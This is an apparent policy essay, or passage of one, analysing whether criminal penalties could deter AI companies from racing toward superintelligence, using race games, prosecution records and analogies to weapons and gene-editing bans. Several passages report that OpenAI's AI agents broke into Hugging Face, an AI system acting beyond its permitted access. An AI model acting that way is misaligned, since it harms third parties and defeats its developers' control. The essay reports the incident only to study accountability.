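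Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm recently showed how incriminating a safety report can be. At a Senate hearing described in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), he suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of the summer's breach. He said the result would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". Ohm was arguing for accountability, but a company's lawyers could respond by advising it to publish less next time.

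Much of what the public knows about these incidents came from companies that may not have had to reveal it. Slabe cites an analysis in Lawfare which found that state AI laws arguably did not require anyone to report the Hugging Face incident. A harsh criminal law could end this voluntary disclosure. Lawmakers could make the reports compulsory, and American companies, unlike their executives, have no constitutional right to withhold records that incriminate them. But compulsion works only on records that exist, so it would do little about a test an engineer decided not to run or a worry the engineer raised only in conversation.

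Aviation offers a partial solution. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA runs, and the aviation regulator generally does not use the reports to punish them. This protection does not cover accidents or criminal offences. If a bill made any reckless step towards superintelligence a crime, a system for AI developers with similar exclusions might not protect reports of the incidents that regulators most needed to hear about. The law would have to explicitly bar prosecutors from using a prompt and honest report against the people who made it, but let them use other evidence.

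### From investigation to charge

Prosecutors may be unable to charge anybody even when they know what happened. The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break into another company. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the act as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, an AI governance lawyer, thought that the argument would change after a second or third incident, because companies could no longer say they did not know their agents might do this. If Kajunju is right, public reports of such incidents make later prosecutions easier.

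Criminal cases against large companies are rare even when the law is clear. Federal courts sentenced 4,946 organisations over thirty years, or about 165 a year, according to the US Sentencing Commission's *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2022). By 2021 the yearly number had fallen to about 90. Around 70% of the 4,946 had fewer than 50 employees.

Large companies more often negotiate a deferred prosecution agreement, or an agreement under which prosecutors file no charges. In *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat*, Garrett (2015) examined 306 such agreements from 2001 to 2014. Prosecutors charged individual employees in only about a third of the cases, and most of those charged were not senior executives. This is a discouraging sign for a bill that relies on the threat of prison for senior executives.

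The Boeing case led to no convictions, although detection was easy. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the aviation regulator, but suspended the charge in an agreement worth $2.5 billion. A jury acquitted the only individual they charged, a former chief technical pilot. In 2024 the Justice Department said that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal, and in 2025 the department decided not to prosecute. The judge dismissed the case that November.

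Even after a conviction, the president may pardon the offender. In March 2025 President Trump pardoned the company behind BitMEX, a cryptocurrency exchange, about two months after a court had fined it $100 million for failures in its controls against money laundering. This appears to have been the first presidential pardon of a company. Trump also pardoned BitMEX's founders and Trevor Milton, the founder of the truck maker Nikola, who had not yet begun a four-year sentence for misleading investors. In October 2025 he pardoned Changpeng Zhao, the founder of the exchange Binance, who had already served four months. Zhao and BitMEX were both convicted of the kind of compliance failure that Slabe offers as a precedent for an AI offence.

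An executive who sees a one-in-four chance of a pardon would lower the 11% in the opening example to about 8%. The leader of an AI company that the government considers vital to competition with China might reasonably expect a higher chance of a pardon. A president can pardon only federal crimes, so state laws against the same conduct would preserve part of the threat of punishment.

### Years in court, months between models

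Prosecutors also have to finish before the result stops mattering. The table gives the time that some well-known cases took.

| Case | First public trouble | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX | November 2022 | Convicted in November 2023 | 1 year |
| Elizabeth Holmes, founder of the blood-testing company Theranos | October 2015 | Convicted in January 2022 | 6 years 3 months |
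| Boeing | October 2018 | Case dismissed in November 2025 | 7 years 1 month |

Anthropic released new versions of its largest Claude model in May, August and November 2025. At that pace, a developer could release about 25 more models between the first newspaper article and the verdict if its case took as long as Holmes's. By then, the forbidden model would be obsolete or so powerful that the verdict would hardly matter.

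Bankman-Fried's conviction shows that prosecutors can move much faster. They arrested him about a month after FTX failed, and three of his closest colleagues pleaded guilty and testified against him. But with FTX gone, those colleagues had little left to protect. The staff of an AI company that had just built the most valuable product in the world would have much more to protect.

Civil authorities often act sooner. California sued OpenAI about four months after the July breach. That is still longer than the hypothetical 100-day training run, so only an emergency order would have a good chance of coming before the run ended.

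### Investigations in Florida and Paris

Prosecutors have begun to investigate AI companies over their chatbots' interactions with users, but not over the building of dangerous models. In spring 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI after prosecutors read conversations between ChatGPT and the man who shot and killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. His office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, quotes him as saying that ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person. The investigation is meant to determine whether OpenAI is criminally responsible.

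On 1 June Uthmeier also filed a civil suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman for allegedly concealing risks. The criminal investigation was still open then (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). In September he proposed a law that would create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). A prosecutor confident of convicting OpenAI under existing law would have less need of a new one. Later that month Uthmeier tried a faster route than a conviction, with a filing in the civil suit that sought to prevent OpenAI from continuing development (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*).

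The Paris investigation has gone further but is also slow. It concerns Elon Musk's social network X and its chatbot Grok, which Musk's company xAI develops. Prosecutors opened it on 12 January 2025 after two complaints about biased algorithms, Reuters reported, and later widened it several times. Tech Policy Press' *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* dates a raid on X's French premises to February 2026. Musk did not appear when prosecutors summoned him for questioning on 20 April 2026, and investigating judges took over the case in May, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

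On 7 May, the Paris prosecutor's office listed nine groups of suspected offences (Parquet de Paris, 2026). They include complicity in possessing sexual images of children, distributing AI-generated sexual images of people without their consent, and using Grok to deny crimes against humanity. The office asked the judges to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, which comes before any trial. If they did not appear, the judges could issue a warrant with the same effect. Musk had denied the initial accusations and called the investigation politically motivated.

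*Elon Musk* (Noude, 2026) reports that in late August one of the prosecutors, Johanna Brousse, was still calling for that step against Musk in a forthcoming book. By then the investigation had lasted more than nineteen months. The evidence was also much easier to find than evidence of secret training would be, because Grok had published its answers on a social network where anyone could read them.

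## How competition weakens or strengthens the threat

Prosecutors who are slow and often fail might still deter a company that has little to gain from breaking the law. That gain was fixed in the single-company formula, but when companies compete, it depends on what their rivals do. A company has more reason to break a ban if it expects a rival to build superintelligence first, and less if it trusts its rivals to stop.

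### A game between two companies

Suppose two developers must each choose between racing to superintelligence and holding back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 6, in units that combine money, safety and whatever else its leaders care about. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 0. If both race, they spend heavily and take more risks, so each gets only 3. The law reduces the payoff of any developer that races by an expected penalty, c. The first number in each cell of the table is the developer's payoff, and the second is its rival's.

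| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 6, 6 | 0, 8 − c |
| Company races | 8 − c, 0 | 3 − c, 3 − c |

Without a penalty, each company does better by racing. It gets 8 instead of 6 if its rival holds back, and 3 instead of 0 if its rival races. So both race and get 3, although both would get 6 if they held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the same ranking, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, to set out the case for racing before they argue against it.

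A company gains 2 by racing if its rival holds back and 3 if its rival races. If the penalty c is below 2, both companies still race and both incur the penalty. At a c of 1.5, each ends up with 1.5 instead of 3, so a weak law makes both companies worse off without making anyone safer. If c is above 3, holding back is best whatever the rival does, and neither company incurs the penalty.

When the penalty is between 2 and 3, the result depends on what the companies expect of each other. With a penalty of 2.5, a company whose rival holds back gets 6 by also holding back and 5.5 by racing. If the rival races, the company gets 0 by holding back and 0.5 by racing. The outcome is stable whether both companies hold back or both race, because neither gains by changing course alone.

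Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 6q on average, and racing is worth q(8 − c) + (1 − q)(3 − c). Holding back is better if

q > 3 − c

When c is 2.1, a company holds back only if it is more than 90% sure that its rival will too, but when c is 2.9, being 10% sure is enough. Within this range, a government could therefore encourage companies to hold back either by raising the penalty or by giving them more reason to trust each other, for instance by having inspectors confirm that each is complying.

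Trust is harder to establish among several companies. If there are five, one company that races may be enough to spoil the result for the other four. In that case, at a c of 2.5, a company will hold back only if it thinks all four others are more likely than not to hold back too. If the four decide independently, each must be about 84% likely to hold back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they consider that certainty implausible and argue that an actor can influence whether its opponent races. They were writing mainly about countries. A law could similarly influence whether companies race if each saw the others preparing to obey it.

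### When the winner escapes punishment

A penalty c of 3.5 is enough to stop both companies from racing. But suppose a company that breaks the law escapes punishment half the time because it has won, since by then the government may depend on its models or the president may pardon its leaders. The expected penalty falls to 1.75, which is below 2, so both companies race again. The original penalty would have to exceed 6 to rule out racing.

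This calculation assumes that the loser of a two-way race escapes the penalty as often as the winner. If only the winner can escape, and each company has an even chance of winning, the expected penalty in a two-way race is 2.625. Racing is still worth 0.375 more than holding back, so the result is the same.

A larger prize therefore weakens the threat in two ways, because it increases the gain from racing and lowers the chance of punishment. Longer prison sentences do little to offset that lower chance if the winner never serves them.

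A law that punishes only losers could even make a race more dangerous. Suppose the winner of a two-way race gets 6 and the loser gets 0, which gives the average of 3 in the table. If only the loser receives a penalty of 3.5, the gap between winning and losing grows from 6 to 9.5. A company that has already started to race then has more reason to hurry and skip safety tests. The authorities can avoid this by acting before anyone has won, which is another argument for early arrests and orders to stop work.

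### When the law binds every rival

Competition can also make a penalty more effective. Suppose a company's rival is racing beyond the law's reach, perhaps in another country. A penalty of 2.5 would not stop the company, because racing would still be worth 0.5 and holding back would be worth nothing. The penalty would have to exceed 3. But if the penalty of 2.5 applied to both companies, and each expected the other to obey, both would hold back. A law that binds every rival can work with a lower penalty than a law that binds only one, because it removes the fear of falling behind.

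Rivals also have a reason to help enforce such a law. A company that holds back while the other races gets 0 instead of 6, so it has much to gain from reporting the violation early enough for the authorities to stop it. Frontier developers hire each other's engineers and buy from the same suppliers, so they may well hear of a secret project before an inspector does. But they could also make false accusations to slow a competitor, so the authorities would have to check each report.

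### Developers that cut corners on safety

In the two-company game, a developer either races or holds back. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) instead let each team of developers choose a safety level between 0 and 1. Each team also has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum of μ. A team's score is its skill level minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

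A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If the n teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, each of them settles on a safety level of

s = μ / (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. The table gives the chance of disaster that follows from the paper's formulas when μ is 1, so that skill matters as much as caution.

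| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's skill | Teams know only their own skill | Teams know everybody's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity makes a disaster more likely in all these cases, and more teams usually do too. But when teams know only their own skill, and skill matters much more than caution, extra teams can reduce the danger because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to win.

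The danger also rises when the teams know every team's skill, because a leader with a close rival then drops its precautions to stay ahead. A law that made developers publish the abilities of their unreleased models might have the same effect. Publishing whether each developer has obeyed the law should be safer, since rivals would learn less about who is ahead.

Armstrong and colleagues' model includes no regulator, and its teams cannot choose to stay out of the race, but a penalty is easy to add. Suppose the penalty is proportional to the share of precautions a team drops, reaching k for a team that drops them all. When teams know nobody's skill, the safety level becomes μ × (1/n + k) / e, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity and μ are both 1, a k of 0.5 is enough to remove the risk of disaster with two teams. With five teams, k must be 0.8, or four-fifths of the value of a successful AI. More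 competitors therefore require a heavier penalty, and it works only if it also applies to the winner.

### Sanctions that slow a developer down

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) includes sanctions in a model where two developers compete over many rounds for a large prize. A safe developer pays a small cost in each round and moves at a speed of 1. An unsafe one pays nothing and moves faster, but if it wins, a disaster may wipe out everything it has earned. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy has been more profitable.

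Suppose an unsafe developer moves at a speed of 1.5 and has a 60% risk of disaster. With the paper's prize of 10,000 and an average race of 100 rounds, two safe developers each earn about 50 per round from the prize. An unsafe developer earns 60 against a safe one, which gets almost nothing, and two unsafe developers earn 30 each. This is nearly the same dilemma as in the two-company game, except that these payoffs account for the risk of disaster.

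At this speed, the dilemma exists when the risk of disaster is between 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers choose safety without any sanction. Below 33%, unsafe development is better for both. At a risk of 20%, for example, two unsafe developers earn 60 each, while two safe ones earn 50 each.

In this model, a safe developer can sanction an unsafe one, which it might do by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. The sanction slows both developers. When there is a dilemma, sanctions reduce unsafe behaviour even if they slow both developers equally. But when the risk is low, sanctions that greatly slow the unsafe developer and barely slow the safe one also suppress fast development that would have left both better off, which the paper calls over-regulation.

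Rewarding safe developers by speeding up their work avoids over-regulation, but under most conditions it reduces unsafe behaviour less than sanctions do. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when the size of the risk is unknown and sanctions when the risk is clearly high. This advice is hard to apply to superintelligence because people disagree widely about the risk.

An earlier version of the model, *To regulate or not* (2019), included a simple form of regulation in which unsafe developers might get caught in any round. The 2020 paper reports that its results hold even if a developer that gets caught loses everything it earned in that round. This is because the prize is so much larger than the income along the way. The two developers share 4 per round, or 400 over 100 rounds, while the prize is 10,000. A fine based on an AI company's current turnover could fail for the same reason,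 but an order to stop training would affect the company's chance of winning.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models another version, in which two developers can promise each other to be safe and only those that break the promise are punished. A developer that refuses to promise can take risks without punishment, but developers that are willing to promise will not act safely when competing with it. Unsafe behaviour becomes less common when there is a dilemma, and useful risk-taking survives when the danger is low. It makes little difference whether the other developer or an outside institution imposes the punishment. When punishment is inefficient, some developers promise to be safe and then break the promise.

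California's SB 53 works a little like this, because it penalises a developer for breaking its own safety framework. But the idea suits ordinary products better than superintelligence. In all these versions, a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk. If an unsafe system could kill people outside the race, a developer that refused to promise anything would most need punishing. Leaving out harm to the public also makes over-regulation look more common than it is. At a 20% risk, for example, unsafe development is better for the two developers, but perhaps not for everyone else.

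### A disaster that everyone shares

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes the opposite assumption, that a disaster hurts the winner and the loser equally. The paper studies the moment when either of two players could deploy AGI. The system is worth V if it works, which happens with probability π. Otherwise it does damage of D to each player. Deploying costs I. If the winner takes everything, the two players get

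Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected damage, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following, leaving πV − I. Each player wants to deploy first whenever πV − I is positive, no matter how bad the disaster would be.

Suppose π is 0.8, D is $1 trillion for each player, I is $100 billion and V is $300 billion. The leader expects to lose $60 billion and the follower $200 billion, so each player would rather lead. If the damage doubles, the leader expects to lose $260 billion and the follower $400 billion, so leading is still better by $140 billion.

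Players deploy at an expected loss across a range of values that Tan calls the "suicide region". In this example it runs from $125 billion to $375 billion, and a larger D raises its upper limit. The paper contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that does not attack can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives each side more reason to wait.

A penalty that falls only on the leader still affects its choice between deploying and waiting. Tan calculates that a liability of 2D, or $2 trillion here, would make the leader wait until deployment was worthwhile for both players together. Tan acknowledges that no company could pay that much, but smaller penalties would still narrow the suicide region.

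The $2 trillion figure is so large because, in the equation, the developer pays the penalty only if the system fails, which happens 20% of the time. The paper also describes a deposit that a developer would forfeit for deploying without a safety certificate, whether or not the system failed. If the developer were sure to lose it, a $400 billion deposit would have the same effect as the $2 trillion penalty. This is Shavell's argument for punishing the risky act instead of the harm, and it supports licensing over liability after a disaster.

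Tan warns that a leader might still accept the penalty to gain total dominance, and suggests sharing the prize as well. In the example, guaranteeing the loser 40% of the system's value would eliminate the suicide region without any penalty. A law that forced the winner to share could make a criminal penalty easier to set, but the law would work only if the winner were too weak to defy it.

Developers who trust themselves more than their rivals are harder to deter. If a company thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, then by its own estimate, deploying first prevents $100 billion of expected damage to itself. That covers the cost of deployment, so the company would deploy even if the system were worth nothing to it. Many founders seem to believe their own systems are safer, and a penalty would have to outweigh the benefit they see in deploying first.

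Tan's argument depends on the assumption that if one player waits, the rival deploys instead, with the same chance of disaster. If a law stopped both players, each would get 0 instead of expecting to lose at least $60 billion. So players in the suicide region should welcome a ban that bound them both. Tan doubts that voluntary agreements to pause would work, because they leave the rewards for racing unchanged.

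Tan's model includes no police or trials, and a player deploys before anyone can intervene. Tan also assumes the race is already under way. The paper cites a RAND report in which Abraham, Kavner and Moon model the decision to enter the race and find that mutual restraint can be stable if the risk from AGI outweighs the first mover's gain. A criminal law would probably work better at that earlier stage, when companies can still see each other holding back and investigators have time to act.

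Tan also expects reliable monitoring to calm a race while both players are far from AGI. Once one of them gets close, its rival may rush out an unsafe system before it loses. Inspectors would therefore need the power to stop a project as well as to report on it.

### Competition and cheating

There is some direct evidence that competition leads companies to break rules. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 testing stations. Drivers want their cars to pass, so a station can attract customers by illegally passing cars that should fail. Stations with more competitors passed a larger share of cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed.

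This is a correlation, and stations in crowded areas might have tested cleaner cars. But the loss of customers supports the explanation that competition pressured the stations. Bennett and colleagues think this happens especially where firms cannot compete freely on price. AI developers can win business by cutting their prices instead. Also, the drivers wanted the violation itself, whereas AI customers want capable models and mostly do not care whether a developer broke a law to build them.

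The study may be more relevant to the companies that inspect AI developers. If developers choose and pay their own evaluators, the evaluators could compete for business by being lenient, as the testing stations apparently did. A regulator could prevent this by assigning evaluators to developers and paying them from a common fund.

Competition can also encourage good behaviour. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that new employees at Anthropic often tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in it. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, and the practices he describes require a much smaller sacrifice than giving up superintelligence. Still, even a small benefit would matter in the two-company game. If a company that held back alone got 1 instead of 0, because good engineers and cautious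 customers preferred it, any penalty above 2 would stop both companies.

### Whether companies would welcome a binding rule

In the game, a penalty above 3 raises each company's result from 3 to 6, and no company incurs it. Companies in that position should want the law but oppose a weak penalty, which would worsen their results without stopping the race.

Some people in the industry describe their position this way. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement in July 2026 that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked for government support. Joe Benton, who had left a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped. If a company stops, he wrote, less conscientious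 people take its place (Associated Press, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down*, 2026).

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for the industry to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier developer, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to accepting the evaluators. Amodei considers them essential for verifying any promise to slow down. In the game, they would raise q, each company's confidence that its rival is holding back.

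The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes Amodei calling regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method, because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". In the game, the same reasoning supports a law that binds every rival.

Other executives were less specific. Sam Altman agreed on the need to slow down and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI too, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan, and that Anthropic and Musk's xAI were still raising or seeking investment. A public statement is easy to make, so it is weak evidence that a company would accept a penalty. Admitting evaluators is better evidence, because evaluators might find something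 embarrassing.

These events also bear on Tan's prediction that a limited disaster will not slow the race unless it changes the rewards. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that OpenAI paused some training and temporarily stopped work on its next model after the July break-in. The break-in also clearly influenced what executives said. But pausing is much easier than giving up the rewards of winning the race, and Tan allows that a disaster could slow the race if it persuaded regulators to impose liability.

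A developer who supports slowing AI may still oppose banning it. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law with mandatory risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. But he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He would presumably oppose a law that made building superintelligence a crime, but might accept penalties for breaking a speed limit.

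### The antitrust suit

Companies that try to slow down together without a law requiring it face another legal risk. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the developer of Musk's chatbot Grok. They claimed that public statements by the companies' executives amounted to an illegal agreement to slow development, which would give paying customers less for their money. Much of the alleged coordination took place on one day, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei's essay.

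Antitrust law can discourage companies from holding back. If the risk of an antitrust lawsuit reduces the value of holding back together from 6 to 5 for each company, the smallest penalty that could make holding back stable rises from 2 to 3.

A statute would largely remove this problem, because companies that each obey a law do not need an agreement. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to AI companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Huamani adds that they also do not object to a company slowing down by itself.

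Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow certain safety conversations. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation. Several current and former antitrust officials also doubted that an exemption was necessary. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law does not prohibit legitimate safety and security work.

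Antitrust law may treat an agreement on how fast to develop models differently from sharing information about a dangerous flaw. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that official guidance from 2014 on sharing information about cyber threats does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat such an agreement as competitors restricting output. The companies' lawyers are therefore likely to prefer a rule that the government imposes.

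### Who gains from a slower race

Critics suspect that AI companies want a rule out of self-interest. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because new rules can protect them from competitors (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to a few companies writing the rules under an antitrust waiver. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but observes that Anthropic was winning it when Amodei asked everyone to slow down.

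The companies in the two-company game are identical, so the game leaves out how a leader's interests differ from its rival's. A leader that expected a payoff of 7 from an open race would lose by accepting a rule that gave every company 6. It might support a different rule that preserved its lead and gave it 8 and its rival 4. The rival might accept that rule too if it expected less than 4 from racing. A leader could therefore ask for a slowdown out of self-interest or out of fear, and outsiders could not tell which from its statements alone.

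The details of the rule they support would reveal more. Expensive paperwork is hardest on small companies, while a fixed limit on what any model may do stops the leader first. A leader that asked for such a limit, with penalties for its own executives, would give up something its rivals could not yet do.

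## Bans on other technologies, and developers beyond the law's reach

A leading developer that accepted such a limit would still have rivals in countries without one. Governments have banned other dangerous technologies that people could develop abroad, and several of those bans seem to have held. But criminal penalties were only one part of each ban, and people also had other reasons not to develop these technologies. Nuclear weapons require material that hardly anyone can get, and there is no market for anthrax. These bans can help predict whether criminal penalties would deter the development of superintelligence only if the effect of the penalties can be separated from the other reasons people complied.

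### Private nuclear weapons

Sanders and Casar describe their bill's 20-year maximum as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but American law is harsher. The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* sets a minimum of 25 years and a maximum of life for anyone who breaks the ban on atomic weapons. Their maximum is closer to the penalties for lesser crimes, such as knowingly supporting the nuclear programme of a foreign terrorist power, which carries up to 20 years under the U.S. Code's *Participation in nuclear and weapons of mass destruction threats* (2018).

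As far as anyone knows, no private person or company has ever broken the ban by building a nuclear weapon. Until 1969 the maximum sentence was five years, unless the offender meant to harm the United States or help a foreign country. Congress then raised it to ten years, and in 2004 it introduced the 25-year minimum. Since nobody built a bomb under the five-year maximum, the heavier sentences can't explain the ban's record.

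Scarce material is a much better explanation than criminal penalties for why companies don't build nuclear bombs. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes a large industrial plant that governments watch closely. A company would also have no lawful customer for a bomb, and it can make money from nuclear technology by building power stations instead.

AI chips are scarce too, and only a few companies can make the best ones. But frontier developers already own hundreds of thousands of them and use them for lawful work. The comparison with nuclear weapons would be closer if five private companies held tonnes of plutonium and the law forbade them only to assemble it into a bomb. Nobody has tested a criminal penalty under those conditions.

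### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 require their members to prohibit these weapons at home. The chemical treaty explicitly requires criminal laws that apply to members' own nationals anywhere in the world. It also has an inspectorate that visits chemical plants, which the biological treaty lacks. In the United States, making a biological weapon carries up to life in prison. Congress passed that law only in 1990, fifteen years after the biological treaty took effect.

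In 1995, the religious cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people. Japan had a law against biological weapons at the time, but not yet one against chemical weapons. Murder already carried the death penalty, but that did not stop the cult. The cult's lack of skill limited the damage more than the law did. Its sarin was impure, and the anthrax strain it had tried to spread two years earlier was harmless to people.

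Aum's leaders were unusual in wanting mass death, and penalties are unlikely to deter such people. Most chemists and biologists do not want mass death, so their restraint is weak evidence that the penalty works. AI executives fall between these groups, because they do not want a catastrophe but do want the system that might cause one. Many of their colleagues would also admire them for building it. The weapons bans are supported by stigma, and a similar stigma against building such AI would have to develop almost from nothing.

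The worst known violation of the Biological Weapons Convention was by a government, the Soviet Union, which signed the treaty and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The authorities blamed the deaths on bad meat, and nobody went to prison for building the weapons.

### He Jiankui and gene-edited babies

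Editing the genes of human embryos resembles AI development more closely, because private scientists can do it, some patients want it, and its supporters think it will do good. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. According to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019), his team had forged an ethics certificate and recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV, aiming to produce children who would resist the virus. Two of the women gave birth to three babies.

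A court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, for illegal medical practice. One colleague received two years, and another a suspended sentence of 18 months. The verdict came 13 months after the announcement, which is fast compared with corporate prosecutions. But the authorities began investigating only because he had made his work public, and by then it was too late to prevent the births. In 2021, China made implanting a gene-edited embryo a specific crime, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

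As of July 2026, He Jiankui was still the only researcher known to have implanted edited embryos (McCarthy, 2026, *Girl's undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags*). The bans appear to have deterred others, but demand was also weak. On KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies*, Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist at Berkeley, explained that parents can already avoid most inherited diseases by choosing among embryos. If both parents carry a faulty gene, each embryo usually has a one-in-four chance of the disease. With four embryos, the chance that all four have it is (1/4)^4, or about 0.4%, so editing would help very few couples. Developers of superintelligence have no such substitute, unless safer and more limited models turn out to be nearly as profitable.

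He Jiankui's later career suggests that prison changed his conduct more than his views. Vesti.bg's *Китайският д-р Франкенщайн*, a Bulgarian account of an interview in The New York Times, reports that he is editing genes again, though only in mice. The authorities have taken his passport. He does not apologise for the experiment and says that people were not yet ready for it. He says a government-funded medical academy in Shenzhen recently offered him a post. Benjamin Hurlbut, a scholar at Arizona State University who has known him for years, thinks China now sees him as a potential asset in its rivalry with the West.

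He Jiankui's sentence does not seem to have made Chinese gene research much more careful in general. McCarthy describes a young girl who died in 2025 in a gene-therapy trial at a Shanghai hospital, after her parents had paid $860,000 towards the treatment. The hospital's ethics board found that her death was "definitely related" to the treatment, but the penalties were minor and neither the doctors nor their institutions made the death public. Unlike He's edits, the genetic changes would not have passed to her children. Joy Zhang, who studies the governance of Chinese science, still found the trial more worrying than He's case because the scientists were well established. He Jiankui had been a little-known outsider, and outsiders are easier to punish than they are.

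### Companies that wait at the border

American law on gene-edited babies is weaker than an outright ban. Henry Greely, a law professor at Stanford, says in KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies* that no federal statute prohibits editing an embryo. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the transfer of an edited embryo into a woman, and since 2015 Congress has forbidden the agency to consider any application to do so. Starting such a pregnancy without permission would break food and drug law, which usually punishes a first offence with no more than a year in prison.

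Several companies have gone as far as this law allows. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names three start-ups that were interested in editing embryos for pregnancies. One of them, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and a co-founder, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports from Tie's laboratory in New York, which stores donated embryos in liquid nitrogen and tests editing tools on stem cells taken from the embryos. Tie hopes to persuade the public that the benefits outweigh the risks.

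Another company, Preventive, has been looking for places that allow embryo editing, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned*. Katherine Long, one of the reporters, told KQED that the United Arab Emirates was a possibility. Sam Altman's family office is one of Preventive's backers. The founder, Lucas Harrington, says the company will not bring a baby to term until research shows the technology is safe, and he denied a report that Preventive had already found a couple.

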